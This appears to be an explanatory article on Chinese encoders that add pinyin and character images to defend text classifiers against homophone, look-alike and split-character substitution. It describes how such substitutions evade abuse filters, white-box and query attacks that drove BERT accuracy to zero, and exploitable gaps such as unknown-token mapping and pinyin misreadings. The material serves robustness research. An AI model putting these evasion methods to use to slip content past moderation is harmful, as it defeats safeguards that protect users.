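# Phonetic and glyph-aware Chinese encoders as defences against character substitution

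## Why can one changed character mislead a Chinese language model?

Phonetic and glyph-aware Chinese encoders are language models that take in a character's pronunciation and written form (its glyph) as well as the character itself. An encoder turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), which a classifier uses to sort the text, for example into abusive and harmless messages. Many Chinese encoders descend from BERT, which Google released in 2018. The extra inputs are meant to defend against character substitution, in which someone tries to get a message past a classifier by replacing a character with another that sounds the same or looks nearly the same. People can usually still read the sentence, but an ordinary encoder receives a different symbol.

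### Sound and shape in written Chinese

Pinyin is the standard way to write Mandarin pronunciation in Latin letters. A character normally stands for one syllable, and its pinyin has an initial consonant, a final (the vowel and whatever follows it) and a tone (the pitch contour, marked by an accent or a number). 告 is *gào*, with initial g, final ao and fourth tone. 糕, *gāo*, differs from it only in tone. Characters with the same pinyin are homophones, though studies of substitution usually ignore tone when identifying them.

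Many Chinese characters sound alike. *RoCBert* (Su, Shi and colleagues, 2022), which describes an encoder built to withstand altered text, puts the number of pinyin syllables, ignoring tone, at about 400. *ChineseBERT* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021), which describes an encoder with pinyin and image inputs, cites a dictionary count of 7,000 common characters. On those figures, about 17 common characters share each syllable on average. About 700 of the 7,000 also have more than one pronunciation. For example, 乐 is *yuè* when it means music and *lè* when it means happy.

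Many Chinese characters contain a radical, a component that often hints at meaning. For example, 液 (liquid), 河 (river) and 湖 (lake) all contain the water radical. *DISC* (2024) notes that complex characters usually decompose into simpler characters or radicals, which explains why some characters look alike, such as 跟 and 很, whose right halves are the same. Other similar characters, such as 大 and 太, differ by a single stroke.

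Su and colleagues use the sentence "Kobe's spirit is worth studying forever" to show what a writer can do with all this. The sentence's first two characters, *kē* and *bǐ*, transcribe the basketball player's name by sound.

| Version | Text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 科比的精神值得永远学习 | none |
| Homophone | 克比的精神值得永远学习 | 科 (*kē*) becomes 克 (*kè*) |
| Look-alike | 科此的精神值得永远学习 | 比 becomes 此 |
| Split | 禾斗匕匕的精神值得永远学习 | 科 becomes 禾 and 斗; 比 becomes 匕 and 匕 |
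| Pinyin | kebi的精神值得永远学习 | Latin letters replace both characters |

### From a character to a vector

A BERT-style model begins by cutting the text into units. For Chinese the unit is usually the single character, which the model then treats as indivisible, a practice that Si, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models*, criticise because it hides everything below the level of the character. Each unit has a number in a fixed vocabulary, typically of around 20,000 entries, and the number selects a vector from a table that the model learned in training. In symbols, the vector for the character in position *i* is

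*e*ᵢ = *M x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is a column of zeros with a single 1 at the character's number, and *M* is the table, with one column per vocabulary entry. In the common "base" size of BERT each column holds 768 numbers. The model adds information about position, passes the vectors through twelve layers that mix each one with its neighbours, and hands the classifier the final vector of a special marker that stands before the text. The classifier computes a score for every class, and the highest score is the prediction.

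This calculation uses neither sound nor shape. If 科 were entry 5,000 and 克 entry 1,200, the gap between the two numbers would mean nothing. Li, Xue and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Robustness of Speech Translation*, observe that such a scheme makes any pair of characters "as distinct as any other pair". This is true of the numbers but a little too strong for the trained vectors, because training tends to give similar vectors to characters used in similar contexts. 科 appears in words for science and school subjects, 克 in the word for gram and in verbs of overcoming. Their vectors may be close together or far apart, and the shared syllable *ke* does not directly determine which. Conversely, 乐 has two readings but only one number and one starting vector.

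When 克 replaces 科 in the Kobe sentence, only one of the eleven starting vectors changes. Whether the prediction changes too depends on how heavily the classifier relies on the first position and how much information the mixing layers recover from the other ten. Splitting characters disturbs the input more than it appears to on the page, because two characters become four, none of them the original, and every later character moves two places to the right.

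### Accidents and evasion

Wrong characters often reach a classifier by accident. Most people type Chinese by entering pinyin and picking from a list, so choosing the wrong entry tends to produce a perfect homophone. Si and colleagues reproduce such a list for *yi yi*, with 意义 (meaning) close to 异议 (objection). In *CSCD-NS* (2022), a dataset of native speakers' spelling errors, over 97% of the errors had the same pinyin as the right character or were one letter away from it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis Study for Chinese Spelling Check* (2023) repeats an older count in which 83% of spelling errors were due to similar sound, 48% to similar shape and 35% to both.

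Speech recognition also produces this kind of error. In an example from Li and colleagues, a recogniser transcribed 深情 (affection) as 申请 (application), so a sentence about a gift full of affection was translated as saying that the gift contained an application. Their own Chinese recogniser had a word error rate of 9.4%, of which substitutions accounted for 6.4 percentage points.

Other writers disguise their words on purpose. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected Chinese reviews from Google Maps in which customers hid complaints from outsiders. Some used character splitting, writing 口乞 for 吃 (eat). One reviewer wrote "Newspaper eat" in English. Translated into Chinese, this becomes 报吃 (*bào chī*), which sounds like a hurried 不好吃 (*bù hǎo chī*), "not tasty". Such disguises were rare, appearing in 19 (0.35%) of the 5,391 restaurant reviews that Wan and colleagues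 checked by hand. They are more common where writers have to get past a filter. Su and colleagues annotated 50,000 user messages from an online conversation platform and judged 90% of the 2,000 toxic ones to be disguised.

Accidental and deliberate substitutions need different tests. Accidental ones affect whatever character the typist or recogniser happens to get wrong, whereas an evader can choose the character, see how the filter responds and try another.

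### How researchers measure an attack

An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong, ideally while a human reader still takes it to mean the same thing. Four quantities recur in the literature. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on unaltered text. The *modification rate* is the share of characters that the attack changes: one substitution in the Kobe sentence is 1/11, about 9%, so a cap of 20%, which is common, allows two. The *attack success rate* is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an altered version that the model misclassifies. Liu, Cai and Qi (2023), in *Expanding Scope*, follow this convention and skip texts that the model had wrong from the start. *Accuracy under attack* then follows from the other two:

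accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

If an attack succeeds on 40% of the inputs a classifier originally got right, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy drops to 54%. This success rate depends on both the model and the attack. A failed attack shows only that this particular search found no misleading substitution within its limits.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which changes will harm its predictions most. In a *query attack*, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and must try changes repeatedly. Liu and colleagues' version blanks out each word in turn, measures how far the model's confidence falls, and starts substituting at the word whose removal lowered it most. A query attack is closer to the situation of someone trying to get a message past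 a commercial filter.

### The 2020 demonstration

Early evidence that Chinese classifiers were fragile in this way comes from Wang, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers*. They trained a plain BERT-base model, with no phonetic or glyph input, to sort headlines from the Chinese portal Sina into 14 categories, using 585,390 articles. It classified 91.8% of 1,000 test headlines correctly. They then ran a white-box attack, which computed a small shift in the character vectors that would push the model towards a wrong answer and replaced any character whose shifted vector was now closest to a different character's. Accuracy fell to 0%, with an average of 1.583 characters changed per headline.

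The attack's success depended almost entirely on the choice of characters. In the same study, a baseline that replaced two characters per headline more or less at random succeeded 4% of the time. Si and colleagues found a similar pattern with true homophones. When they swapped randomly chosen characters in news titles for random homophones at a rate of 7.5%, or between one and two characters in a title of average length, the accuracy of an ordinary character-based BERT fell from 64.10% to 63.09%. It fell to 25.20% only at a rate of 37.5%. The datasets and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between one point and ninety-two is large enough to be clear anyway.

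One headline reported the killing of a supermarket's female owner (女老板). When the attack changed 女 (female) to 庾, a surname, the classifier's prediction changed from society news to entertainment. Wang and colleagues note that 庾 appeared in the training data only in entertainment news, as part of a celebrity's name. They conjecture that the classifier had learned to rely on characters associated with one category much more than on the sentence as a whole. This is believable, but the evidence comes only from case studies.

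The example also shows a limit of the study as evidence about character substitution, because 庾 is neither a homophone of 女 nor a look-alike. The attack picked characters that were close in the model's vector space, and an evader who wanted to be understood would have chosen differently. Wang and colleagues tested human readers on a second dataset, made up of descriptions of financial accounts, on which the attack again reduced BERT's accuracy to 0%. Ten native speakers, choosing between two labels, were right 84% of the time on clean descriptions and 80% on altered ones. Those descriptions averaged 94 characters, of which the attack had changed only two or three, so plenty of clues remained. The study did not test human readers on the headlines, and the altered headline about the killing no longer tells them that the victim was a woman.

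White-box access to a model's parameters is also a strong assumption, but the attack did not depend on it entirely. Headlines altered to mislead one BERT classifier also lowered another's score to 56.9%, even though the attack had not used the second classifier's parameters.

The results above do not measure current systems. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) reports on a detector of harmful chat dialogue whose F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) rose by 0.011 under homophone and look-alike substitution on 500 samples, a difference the paper does not treat as a benefit. A query attack that substitutes words succeeded against the detector 6% of the time. The characters in the homophone test were not chosen to fool the model, so the test is more like Si and colleagues' random typos than the 2020 attack. Even so, the collapse to zero was found in plain BERT classifiers in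 2020 and should not be quoted as a finding about Chinese language models in general.

### The idea behind the defence

People cope very well with these substitutions. In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) gave three native speakers strings such as 仁截帝聆, which is nonsense as written, and asked for the idiom with the same sound (人杰地灵). The volunteers were right nearly every time. Liu and colleagues had four volunteers rate altered texts from five attacks on a sentiment classifier, and the homophone versions scored highest for both fluency and preserving the original meaning. A reader can recover Kobe (科比) from 克比的精神 by sounding out *kebi*, and from 科此 by noticing that 此 looks like 比.

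Someone who substitutes characters to evade detection still wants to be understood, so the substitute must let readers recover the intended word. A homophone keeps the sound, though sometimes not the tone, and a look-alike keeps most of the shape. An ordinary encoder discards both clues at the first step, when it replaces the character with a number. A phonetic and glyph-aware encoder also uses the character's pinyin and image, which gives the model the same clues as the reader. A change drastic enough to remove both clues will often also stop the reader from recognising the word.

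Work on spelling correction lends this some support. *Read, Listen, and See* (2021) describes REALISE, a corrector that combines meaning, sound and image. An earlier system, SpellGCN, relied on hand-made lists of confusable characters. On error pairs missing from those lists, REALISE corrected 73.5% and SpellGCN corrected 64.6%. In one sentence, REALISE correctly changed 流 (*liú*) to 旅 (*lǚ*), although several other corrections would have made sense. However, these were ordinary mistakes, not ones selected to defeat the corrector.

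A replacement can also be readable without preserving sound or shape, since readers easily follow a synonym that keeps neither. Sound can also mislead. The characters 砖 (brick) and 专 (specialised) are both pronounced *zhuān*, and Chinese internet users write 砖家 for 专家 (expert) to mock experts who talk nonsense. A model that treated the two characters as the same could not distinguish the mocking spelling from the ordinary word, and would confuse bricks with specialities in other text. Li and colleagues recognised this problem in 2018 and therefore gave their translation model both the characters and their pinyin.

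## How are pinyin and character images added to a model's input?

Most encoders that use sound and shape combine a character's token embedding, the vector that a plain BERT looks up by the character's ID, with vectors computed from the character's pinyin or image. They differ in what they compute and in how early the result reaches the layers that combine information across characters.

### Glyce: images added after BERT

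Early attempts to learn from pictures of characters had mixed results. Dai and Cai (2017) found that image-based vectors made a Chinese language model worse. *Glyce* (Meng, Wu and colleagues, 2019) suggested several reasons. Simplified characters have lost much of their pictorial detail, so 人 (person) and 入 (enter) now look very similar, although they looked very different in ancient bronze inscriptions. Networks designed for photographs of around 800×600 pixels are poorly suited to character images of around 12×12. Because there are only about 10,000 characters, a network can memorise them.

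Glyce therefore uses images of each character in eight scripts and styles, including bronze and seal script. A filter 5 pixels wide slides over the 12×12 image and produces 8×8 maps of simple visual features. The network keeps the largest value in each 4×4 block, which leaves a 2×2 grid, and a set of small filters turns the grid into the glyph vector. Meng and colleagues named the network after the *tianzige*, the four-square grid in which beginners practise handwriting. To discourage memorising, they also trained it to identify the character from its glyph vector:

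*L* = (1 − λ) *L*(task) + λ *L*(identify), with λ = λ₀λ₁ᵗ

Here *L* is the error that training reduces, *t* counts passes through the training data, and λ₀ and λ₁ lie between 0 and 1. The identification exercise therefore matters most at the start and less as training continues.

Glyce adds glyph vectors after BERT has processed the sentence. It attaches one to each of BERT's output vectors, and two further layers mix the results. BERT's twelve layers never receive the images, so a substituted character has affected all of them before the model uses its shape.

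Adding Glyce to BERT improved its score on every dataset where Meng and colleagues tried it, usually by less than one point. On ChnSentiCorp, a set of reviews labelled positive or negative, accuracy rose from 95.4% to 95.9%. The largest gain was in named entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations), where F1 on the OntoNotes dataset rose from 79.16 to 81.63, although the paper's abstract gives a gain of 1.5. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, described "small but reliable improvements".

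The gains depended on how the model was trained. On a question-matching dataset, BERT alone was right 87.5% of the time and BERT with Glyce 88.7%, but training both parts together from the start gave 86.8%, worse than using no images. Meng and colleagues suggest that the untrained glyph network gave BERT misleading input early on. They did not test BERT with the two extra layers but without glyph vectors, so some of the improvement may come from the layers.

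### One character through ChineseBERT

ChineseBERT moves the images to the input and adds pinyin. Sun and colleagues illustrate their published code with the sentence 我喜欢猫, "I like cats". With a marker at each end, it has six positions, each with one token number and eight pinyin symbols. In the base version, each of the three channels turns its part of this information into 768 numbers. The steps below follow 猫 (*māo*, cat), and the formulas omit the constant that each linear layer may add.

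**Character.** The token number selects a vector from the learned table, exactly as in BERT:

*c* = *M x*

**Glyph.** The model uses three 24×24 greyscale images of 猫, one each in FangSong (a printed style), XingKai (a flowing handwritten style) and LiShu (the ancient clerical script). Each pixel is a number from 0 to 255. Laid end to end, the three images form a list *v* of 24 × 24 × 3 = 1,728 numbers. Sun and colleagues print 2,352, which would fit 28×28 images and is probably a slip. A linear layer, meaning a single multiplication by a learned matrix, shortens the list:

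*g* = *A v*, where *A* is 768 × 1,728

This layer gives each pixel position its own weights, whereas Glyce uses a sliding filter. The layer therefore has no built-in way to recognise a component that appears in a different place.

**Pinyin.** The model writes *māo* as m, a, o, 1, where 1 is the tone, and fills the remaining four of the eight slots with a dash. Eight slots are enough, since the longest pinyin syllables have six letters and a tone. Each symbol has a learned vector *s*. A convolution of width 2 then applies the same matrix *B* to each pair of neighbouring symbols: ma, ao, o1, 1–, and three pairs of dashes. This gives seven vectors of 768 numbers. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each of the 768 places:

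*p*ₖ = max over *j* = 1, …, 7 of (*B* [*s*ⱼ ; *s*ⱼ₊₁])ₖ

The semicolon means that the two vectors are joined end to end. The result has the same length for short and long syllables.

**Fusion.** The model joins the three vectors into a list of 2,304 numbers, and a learned fusion matrix *F* brings it back to 768:

*f* = *F* [*c* ; *g* ; *p*], where *F* is 768 × 2,304

If *F* is cut into three square blocks, this is the same as

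*f* = *F*₁*c* + *F*₂*g* + *F*₃*p*

Fusion is therefore a weighted sum, and the formula doesn't fix how much the pinyin or the image contributes. Training could make *F*₂ and *F*₃ large, or so small that the model behaves almost like plain BERT.

**Position.** Finally, the model adds a learned vector *q* for the character's place in the sentence:

*h* = *f* + *q*

The vector *h* enters the first of twelve ordinary BERT layers. From there on the architecture is the same as BERT's.

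### Characters with several readings

A dictionary can supply the pinyin of 猫, but the pinyin of 乐 depends on context because the character can be read as *yuè* (music) or *lè* (happy). Its token number and images are the same for both readings, so only *p* differs. Similarly, 还 can be read as *huán*, a verb meaning "return", or *hái*, an adverb meaning "also". To choose the reading that fits the surrounding text, Sun and colleagues use pypinyin, a program that combines dictionary rules with machine-learning models.

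The accuracy of the phonetic input thus depends on the program that generates the pinyin. Sun and colleagues do not report how often pypinyin chose the wrong reading. Errors could well be more common in altered text, because a substitution next to 乐 removes some of the context that identifies its reading. An attacker might then change the pinyin assigned to a character without altering the character itself.

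### Pretraining

Sun and colleagues trained ChineseBERT on about 4 billion characters of web text, using the method BERT introduced, in which the model learns to restore hidden parts of a sentence. They selected 15% of the text for masking, choosing whole words 90% of the time and single characters the rest. Whole-word masking is harder for the model because it hides all three characters of a word like 紫禁城 (the Forbidden City), where 城 is easy to guess from 紫禁.

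A special mask symbol replaced 80% of the selected characters, random characters replaced 10%, and the other 10% stayed the same. About 1.5% of the training text therefore consisted of wrong characters. But BERT's training includes the same kind of noise, and a random character seldom sounds like the one it replaces. The model always had to predict the character, never its pinyin or shape, so training encouraged it to use sound and shape only where they helped it work out a missing character from its neighbours.

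### Results on clean text

Sun and colleagues compared ChineseBERT with several other Chinese BERT-family models. The table gives test scores for the base versions, alongside the best score among the other models on each dataset.

| Task and dataset | ChineseBERT | Best other model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, CJRC (exact match) | 66.2 | 63.8 (RoBERTa) | +2.4 |
| Reading comprehension, CMRC (exact match) | 75.35 | 75.20 (RoBERTa) | +0.15 |
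| Inference between sentences, XNLI (accuracy) | 79.6 | 79.3 (MacBERT) | +0.3 |
| Sentiment, ChnSentiCorp (accuracy) | 95.7 | 95.6 (RoBERTa, MacBERT) | +0.1 |
| Short news, TNEWS (accuracy) | 58.95 | 58.33 (ERNIE) | +0.62 |
| Question matching, LCQMC (accuracy) | 87.4 | 87.2 (ERNIE) | +0.2 |
| Question matching, BQ (accuracy) | 85.2 | 85.3 (BERT-wwm) | −0.1 |
| Named entities, OntoNotes (F1) | 81.65 | 80.87 (BERT) | +0.78 |
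| Named entities, Weibo (F1) | 69.02 | 68.15 (RoBERTa) | +0.87 |

These differences are small except on CJRC. The models also differed in training data and amount of training, so the table cannot show how much pinyin and images contributed. To measure this, Sun and colleagues ran an ablation, pretraining versions of the model without pinyin, images or both. They kept the data, number of steps and model size the same, and tested each version on OntoNotes.

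| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character, image and pinyin | 80.03 | 83.33 | 81.65 |
| Character and pinyin | 77.67 | 82.75 | 80.13 |
| Character and image | 77.54 | 83.65 | 80.48 |
| Character only | 78.22 | 81.37 | 79.76 |

Removing the image lowers the score by 1.52 points, and removing pinyin lowers it by 1.17. Each channel adds less on its own. Pinyin alone improves the plain model by only 0.37 points and images alone by 0.72, while the two together improve it by 1.89, so they may complement each other. But these results come from one task on one dataset, Sun and colleagues do not appear to have repeated the pretraining, and differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be chance.

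The ChineseBERT paper also suggests that the extra channels act as a regulariser, which stops a model from fitting accidents in its training data. If so, the advantage should be greatest when data are scarce. With smaller portions of the OntoNotes training set, ChineseBERT stayed ahead at every size, but its lead was slight below 30% of the data and larger above. The paper attributes this to the glyph and pinyin channels needing enough data to train. This is plausible, but it makes the regulariser account harder to believe.

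None of these experiments tested robustness. All the datasets contain ordinary text, and Sun and colleagues never replaced characters with homophones or look-alikes. They built ChineseBERT to understand Chinese better by using the hints about meaning in a character's components and the differences in meaning between its pronunciations. Other researchers later attacked the model.

The original purpose of these inputs is partly the reverse of what a defence needs. ChineseBERT has a phonetic channel to separate two readings of one character, such as *yuè* and *lè*, whereas a defence against homophones has to connect two characters that share a sound. Similarly, Glyce's bronze script helps to keep 人 and 入 apart, but a defence against look-alikes would need to represent how similar they look today. The same vectors might serve both purposes, but good scores on clean text do not show that they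 do.

### Replacing the character number with its image

*GlyphCRM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) removes the token embedding. It draws each character as a 48×48 image, with 1 wherever a stroke passes and 0 elsewhere. Two more maps of the same size record each pixel's horizontal and vertical position on a scale from −0.2 to 0.2. Two blocks of convolution layers turn the image and both maps into a glyph vector, which replaces *c* at the input. The first block uses unusually large 9×9 filters because strokes cover only a small part of the image.

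GlyphCRM also adds image features from its two convolution blocks inside the first two mixing layers, or Transformer blocks, so the model receives information about shape again after the mixing has begun. It uses character ID numbers only for the output during pretraining, when it has to pick the hidden character from a list of about 18,600.

A model of this kind can process any character that a font can draw. Li and colleagues found that BERT's vocabulary of 21,128 entries lacked between 0.26% and 1.94% of the characters in the test sets they checked. BERT maps all missing characters to the same "unknown" token, which an evader could exploit by substituting a rare look-alike from outside the vocabulary. However, GlyphCRM has no phonetic channel, so it has no advantage over BERT when the substitute is a homophone that looks nothing like the original.

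On clean text, GlyphCRM beat a BERT that the same team had trained on the same 3 million texts from Chinese Wikipedia. It scored 93.08% against 91.25% on ChnSentiCorp, and its F1 for named entities on the MSRA dataset was 86.04 against 77.78. But that BERT was weak. Meng and colleagues had reported an F1 of 94.80 on MSRA for the standard pretrained BERT, although they added a component for assigning the labels. The comparison is good evidence that images can replace character numbers when both models have little training data, but it doesn't show that images beat a well-trained BERT.

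### Spelling out the parts

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *StyleBERT*, described shape with codes instead of pixels. Their model combines four vectors, which for 国 (*guó*, country) come from the following:

- the character's token number;
- its pinyin and tone: g, u, o, 2;
- its five-stroke code, l, g, y, from a typing method that assigns the parts of characters to letter keys;
- its *chaizi*, a list of the parts themselves: 囗, 王, 丶.

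Roughly 1,600 parts share the 26 letters of the five-stroke code, so different parts often get the same letter. The *chaizi* list avoids this by giving each part its own number. It would describe 科 as 禾 and 斗, the same two characters a writer types when splitting it. Lv and colleagues did not test the model on split text, however.

A small network condenses each code into a vector. Lv and colleagues first tried a convolutional network, then a recurrent one, which reads the code symbol by symbol and trained faster. They concatenate the four vectors and pass the result through a linear layer, as ChineseBERT does with three. In one figure caption they describe adding the vectors instead, but the difference is small because concatenation followed by a linear layer amounts to a weighted sum.

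StyleBERT scored 96.0% on ChnSentiCorp, against 95.6% for the best of the other models, and 87.9% on LCQMC, against 87.3%. It trailed MacBERT in reading comprehension, inference and OntoNotes named entity recognition. Without an ablation, the results can't show which of the added codes helped, or whether the gains came from the additional pretraining.

| Model | Sound and shape information | Where it enters | Starting point for training |
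|---|---|---|---|
| Glyce with BERT | Images in several scripts | After BERT's last layer | A finished BERT |
| ChineseBERT | Images in three fonts, pinyin with tone | Input | Random weights |
| GlyphCRM | One image, replacing the token number | Input and first two Transformer blocks | Random weights |
| StyleBERT | Pinyin with tone, five-stroke code, parts | Input | BERT's weights |

RoCBert, the encoder Su and colleagues built for altered text, adds sound and image features in a single layer. Si and colleagues instead changed the units that the text is split into.

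### What the extra channels cost

Sun and colleagues report that ChineseBERT has 147 million parameters (stored numbers that define the model) in its base version and 374 million in its large one. Li and colleagues give 110 million for BERT-base and 95 million for GlyphCRM, which saves space by not having a token table. The learned matrices *A* and *F* account for only about 3 million of the 37 million parameters that ChineseBERT's base version adds to BERT-base's total. Most of the rest are probably the character images, since 1,728 pixels for each of about 21,000 vocabulary entries make about 36 million numbers.

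The images take up this space because the model stores them rather than drawing each character as it processes the text. PaddlePaddle's *Source code for paddlenlp.transformers.chinesebert.modeling* (2021), a version of ChineseBERT for another software library, keeps them in a table and looks them up by token number. Processing a character then requires one lookup for the token embedding, one for the image and eight for the pinyin symbols, followed by the convolution and the two matrix multiplications. *A* and *F* need about 3 million multiplications per character, compared with roughly 85 million for the weights of the twelve layers, so the model runs only slightly slower than BERT. The text also has to go through pypinyin first.

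Once training is over, both *F*₁*c* and *F*₂*g* depend only on the token number. A programmer could add them together in advance, store one vector per character and discard the images without changing any predictions. The glyph channel therefore gives the finished model nothing that a token embedding could not hold. It can still influence which vectors the model learns, because characters with similar images share the weights in *A* during training. Characters outside the vocabulary all share one row of the image table, however different they look, a limitation that GlyphCRM avoids.

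Pretraining is the most demanding part of adding pinyin and character images. Sun and colleagues write that they could not start ChineseBERT from an existing BERT because the structures differ, so they trained the base model from random weights for 500,000 steps and the large one for 280,000. The need for this is less clear than they suggest, since ChineseBERT's upper layers have the same form as BERT's. Lv and colleagues kept BERT's vocabulary and weights, replaced only the input and continued training, which still took another 500,000 steps on text drawn from a collection of 3 billion characters. Glyce needs no new pretraining, but it adds the character images only after BERT has processed the sentence.

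## What stays the same inside the model when a character is replaced?

ChineseBERT computes a character's starting vector with the fusion formula *f* = *F*₁*c* + *F*₂*g* + *F*₃*p*, where *c*, *g* and *p* are the character, glyph and pinyin vectors. The formula shows how much of that starting vector stays the same after a substitution.

### The arithmetic of a substitution

If the substitute has the vectors *c*′, *g*′ and *p*′, the fused vector moves by

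*f*′ − *f* = *F*₁(*c*′ − *c*) + *F*₂(*g*′ − *g*) + *F*₃(*p*′ − *p*)

Suppose someone replaces 科 (*kē*) in Kobe's name with 柯 (*kē*, a surname). Both characters have the same pinyin and tone, so *p*′ = *p* and the last term is zero. The other two terms remain because 柯 has a different token embedding and image.

The substitute in the Kobe sentence was 克 (*kè*), which differs in tone. In the encoding that Sun and colleagues use, k, e, 1 becomes k, e, 4. This changes two of the seven neighbouring pairs the convolution covers and leaves five the same. After max-pooling, *p*′ differs from *p* only where a changed pair gave the largest value before the substitution or gives it afterwards, so the pinyin term shrinks but does not quite reach zero.

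When a look-alike replaces a character, the glyph vector changes by *A*(*v*′ − *v*), where *v* and *v*′ list the pixels of the original and the replacement, so only the pixels that differ affect it. 大 and 太 differ by one dot in each font. The change will usually be small, although a slight sideways shift in a component can alter many pixels. The token embedding and the pinyin may both change completely. The formula doesn't cover character splitting, which turns one position into two.

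A toy example shows the effect, using invented values and two numbers per vector instead of 768. Each term is already multiplied by its matrix.

| | Character term | Glyph term | Pinyin term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Homophone | (−2, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 3) | (−3, 4) |
| Look-alike | (−1, −1) | (1, 0.5) | (−1, 1.5) | (−1, 1) |

The homophone's vector is 6 units from the original's, and the look-alike's is 5. Without the pinyin term, the original and the homophone would be (3, 1) and (−3, 1), which are also 6 units apart. The phonetic channel adds the same term to both vectors, so the distance between them stays the same but they point in more similar directions. Their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) rises from −0.8 to 0.28, and would reach 0.69 if the pinyin term were twice as large. Direction matters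 because BERT-style models rescale each vector before the first layer, so a large shared part makes the remaining difference relatively small.

The two vectors would be equal only if the character and glyph terms cancelled for every pair of homophones. Setting *F*₁ and *F*₂ to zero would achieve this, but the vector would then no longer identify the character. Later layers could learn to disregard the difference, but the design does not force them to. Concatenation thus gives the model a cue to the original character but not invariance, which would mean the same output for both versions.

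### Giving homophones the same tokens

Si and colleagues obtain exact invariance by changing the text before it reaches the model. In the first step of their sub-character tokenization, a program spells each character in pinyin with its tone and adds a separator, #, to keep neighbouring syllables separate. Many characters share a spelling, so the standard version adds a number to tell them apart. The first character of 魑魅魍魉, a word for monsters, becomes chī33#.

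In the second step, a segmentation algorithm treats each spelled-out character like an English word and finds pieces that occur often. The resulting vocabulary has 22,675 entries, of which some are smaller than a character, some are single characters, and many are whole words or phrases.

A variant called NoIndex leaves out the distinguishing number. 意义 (meaning) and 异议 (objection) then both become yì#yì#, and the rest follows automatically:

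same pinyin string → same tokens → same vectors → same output

Each arrow is a fixed calculation, so the result holds for any classifier and any number of substitutions. It depends on three conditions:

- **No distinguishing numbers.** With them, homophones have different spellings again.
- **The same tone, if the encoding includes tone.** As Si and colleagues describe their encoding, 科比 becomes kē#bǐ# and 克比 becomes kè#bǐ#, so the guarantee does not cover the homophone in the Kobe sentence. An encoding without tones would cover it.
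- **The same assigned reading.** 月 (*yuè*, moon) sounds like the second character of 音乐 (*yīnyuè*, music). If the program always spells 乐 as *lè*, replacing it with 月 changes the tokens even though a listener would hear no difference.

Si and colleagues tested the method on six-layer BERT-style models with the same training data and number of parameters. They trained the classifiers on clean text and tested them on text with random homophone swaps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

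| Dataset | Tokenizer | Clean | 15% replaced | 37.5% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNEWS (news topics) | Characters | 64.10 | 58.96 | 25.20 |
| | Pinyin with numbers | 63.68 | 56.67 | 27.53 |
| | Pinyin, NoIndex | 63.28 | 63.28 | 63.28 |
| OCNLI (inference) | Characters | 68.37 | 56.85 | 36.36 |
| | Pinyin with numbers | 67.70 | 54.39 | 37.33 |
| | Pinyin, NoIndex | 67.91 | 67.91 | 67.91 |
| C3 (reading comprehension) | Characters | 53.13 | 49.22 | 43.95 |
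| | Pinyin with numbers | 52.87 | 47.26 | 40.07 |
| | Pinyin, NoIndex | 53.65 | 53.65 | 53.65 |

The constant NoIndex scores confirm that the tokenizer works as designed. The replacements came from a pinyin dictionary, so the scores could not have changed. Real typing and speech errors are a harder test because they can alter the pinyin too. The clean scores are more informative because they show how the invariance affects performance on ordinary text. It lowers scores by 0.8 points on TNEWS and 0.5 on OCNLI, and raises them by 0.5 on C3.

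The protection against homophone substitution came from merging homophones. Pinyin with numbers, which keep homophones distinct, was about as fragile as plain characters, and more fragile on C3. This is probably because the vocabulary stores whole characters and words together with their numbers, so two homophones become unrelated tokens even though they share letters. The spelling itself also seems to matter little on clean text. When Si and colleagues replaced the pinyin with random five-digit codes, average accuracy over seven datasets was 69.95%, compared with 70.16% with pinyin.

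### What merging costs

Merging homophones also merges words with different meanings. 权利 (rights), 权力 (power) and 全力 (with full effort) are all pronounced *quán lì*. A NoIndex tokenizer therefore turns 他有权利 (he has the right) and 他有权力 (he has power) into the same tokens, and no classifier that uses it can give them different labels. It also merges the pronouns 他 (he), 她 (she) and 它 (it), which are all *tā*. In a longer text, the surrounding words would often show which word was meant, but in a short message they may not.

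Zheng and Zhou (2026), in *What If Chinese Were Latinized?*, measured how common such collisions are. They built one vocabulary of about 64,000 entries from Chinese Wikipedia in characters and another from the same text in pinyin. Of the character entries with a counterpart in the pinyin vocabulary, 21% shared it with at least one other entry. Removing tone marks raised that share to 38% and the size of the largest group of merged entries from 41 to 77. Ignoring tone would protect against substitutions like 克 for 科, but it would nearly double the share of entries that collide.

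They then trained small language models (134 million parameters) from scratch on the two versions, keeping tone marks in the pinyin. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the text, was 9.14 per character for the character model and 10.53 for the pinyin model. The pinyin model did worse even though it never had to choose between exact homophones and so had less to predict.

In another test, the models had to choose between the right word and one with the same pinyin, ignoring tone, such as 车站 (*chē zhàn*, station) and 车展 (*chē zhǎn*, car show). In 229 of the 1,000 pairs the tones also matched, so the two options were identical in pinyin and could not be scored. On the other 771, the character model was right 96.1% of the time and the pinyin model 88.9%. Most of this gap has little to do with homophones, since the scores were 97.3% and 90.8% when the wrong option was a word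 of similar meaning but different pronunciation. A shared sound therefore adds less than a point to the pinyin model's disadvantage on pairs it can still distinguish, and the harm is mainly in the pairs that become identical.

These results are harder to reconcile with the small losses that Si and colleagues found on clean text. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, because the topic of a news headline seldom depends on which of two homophones it contains. A filter would have more trouble with puns such as 砖家 for 专家 (expert), because the tokenizer would erase them.

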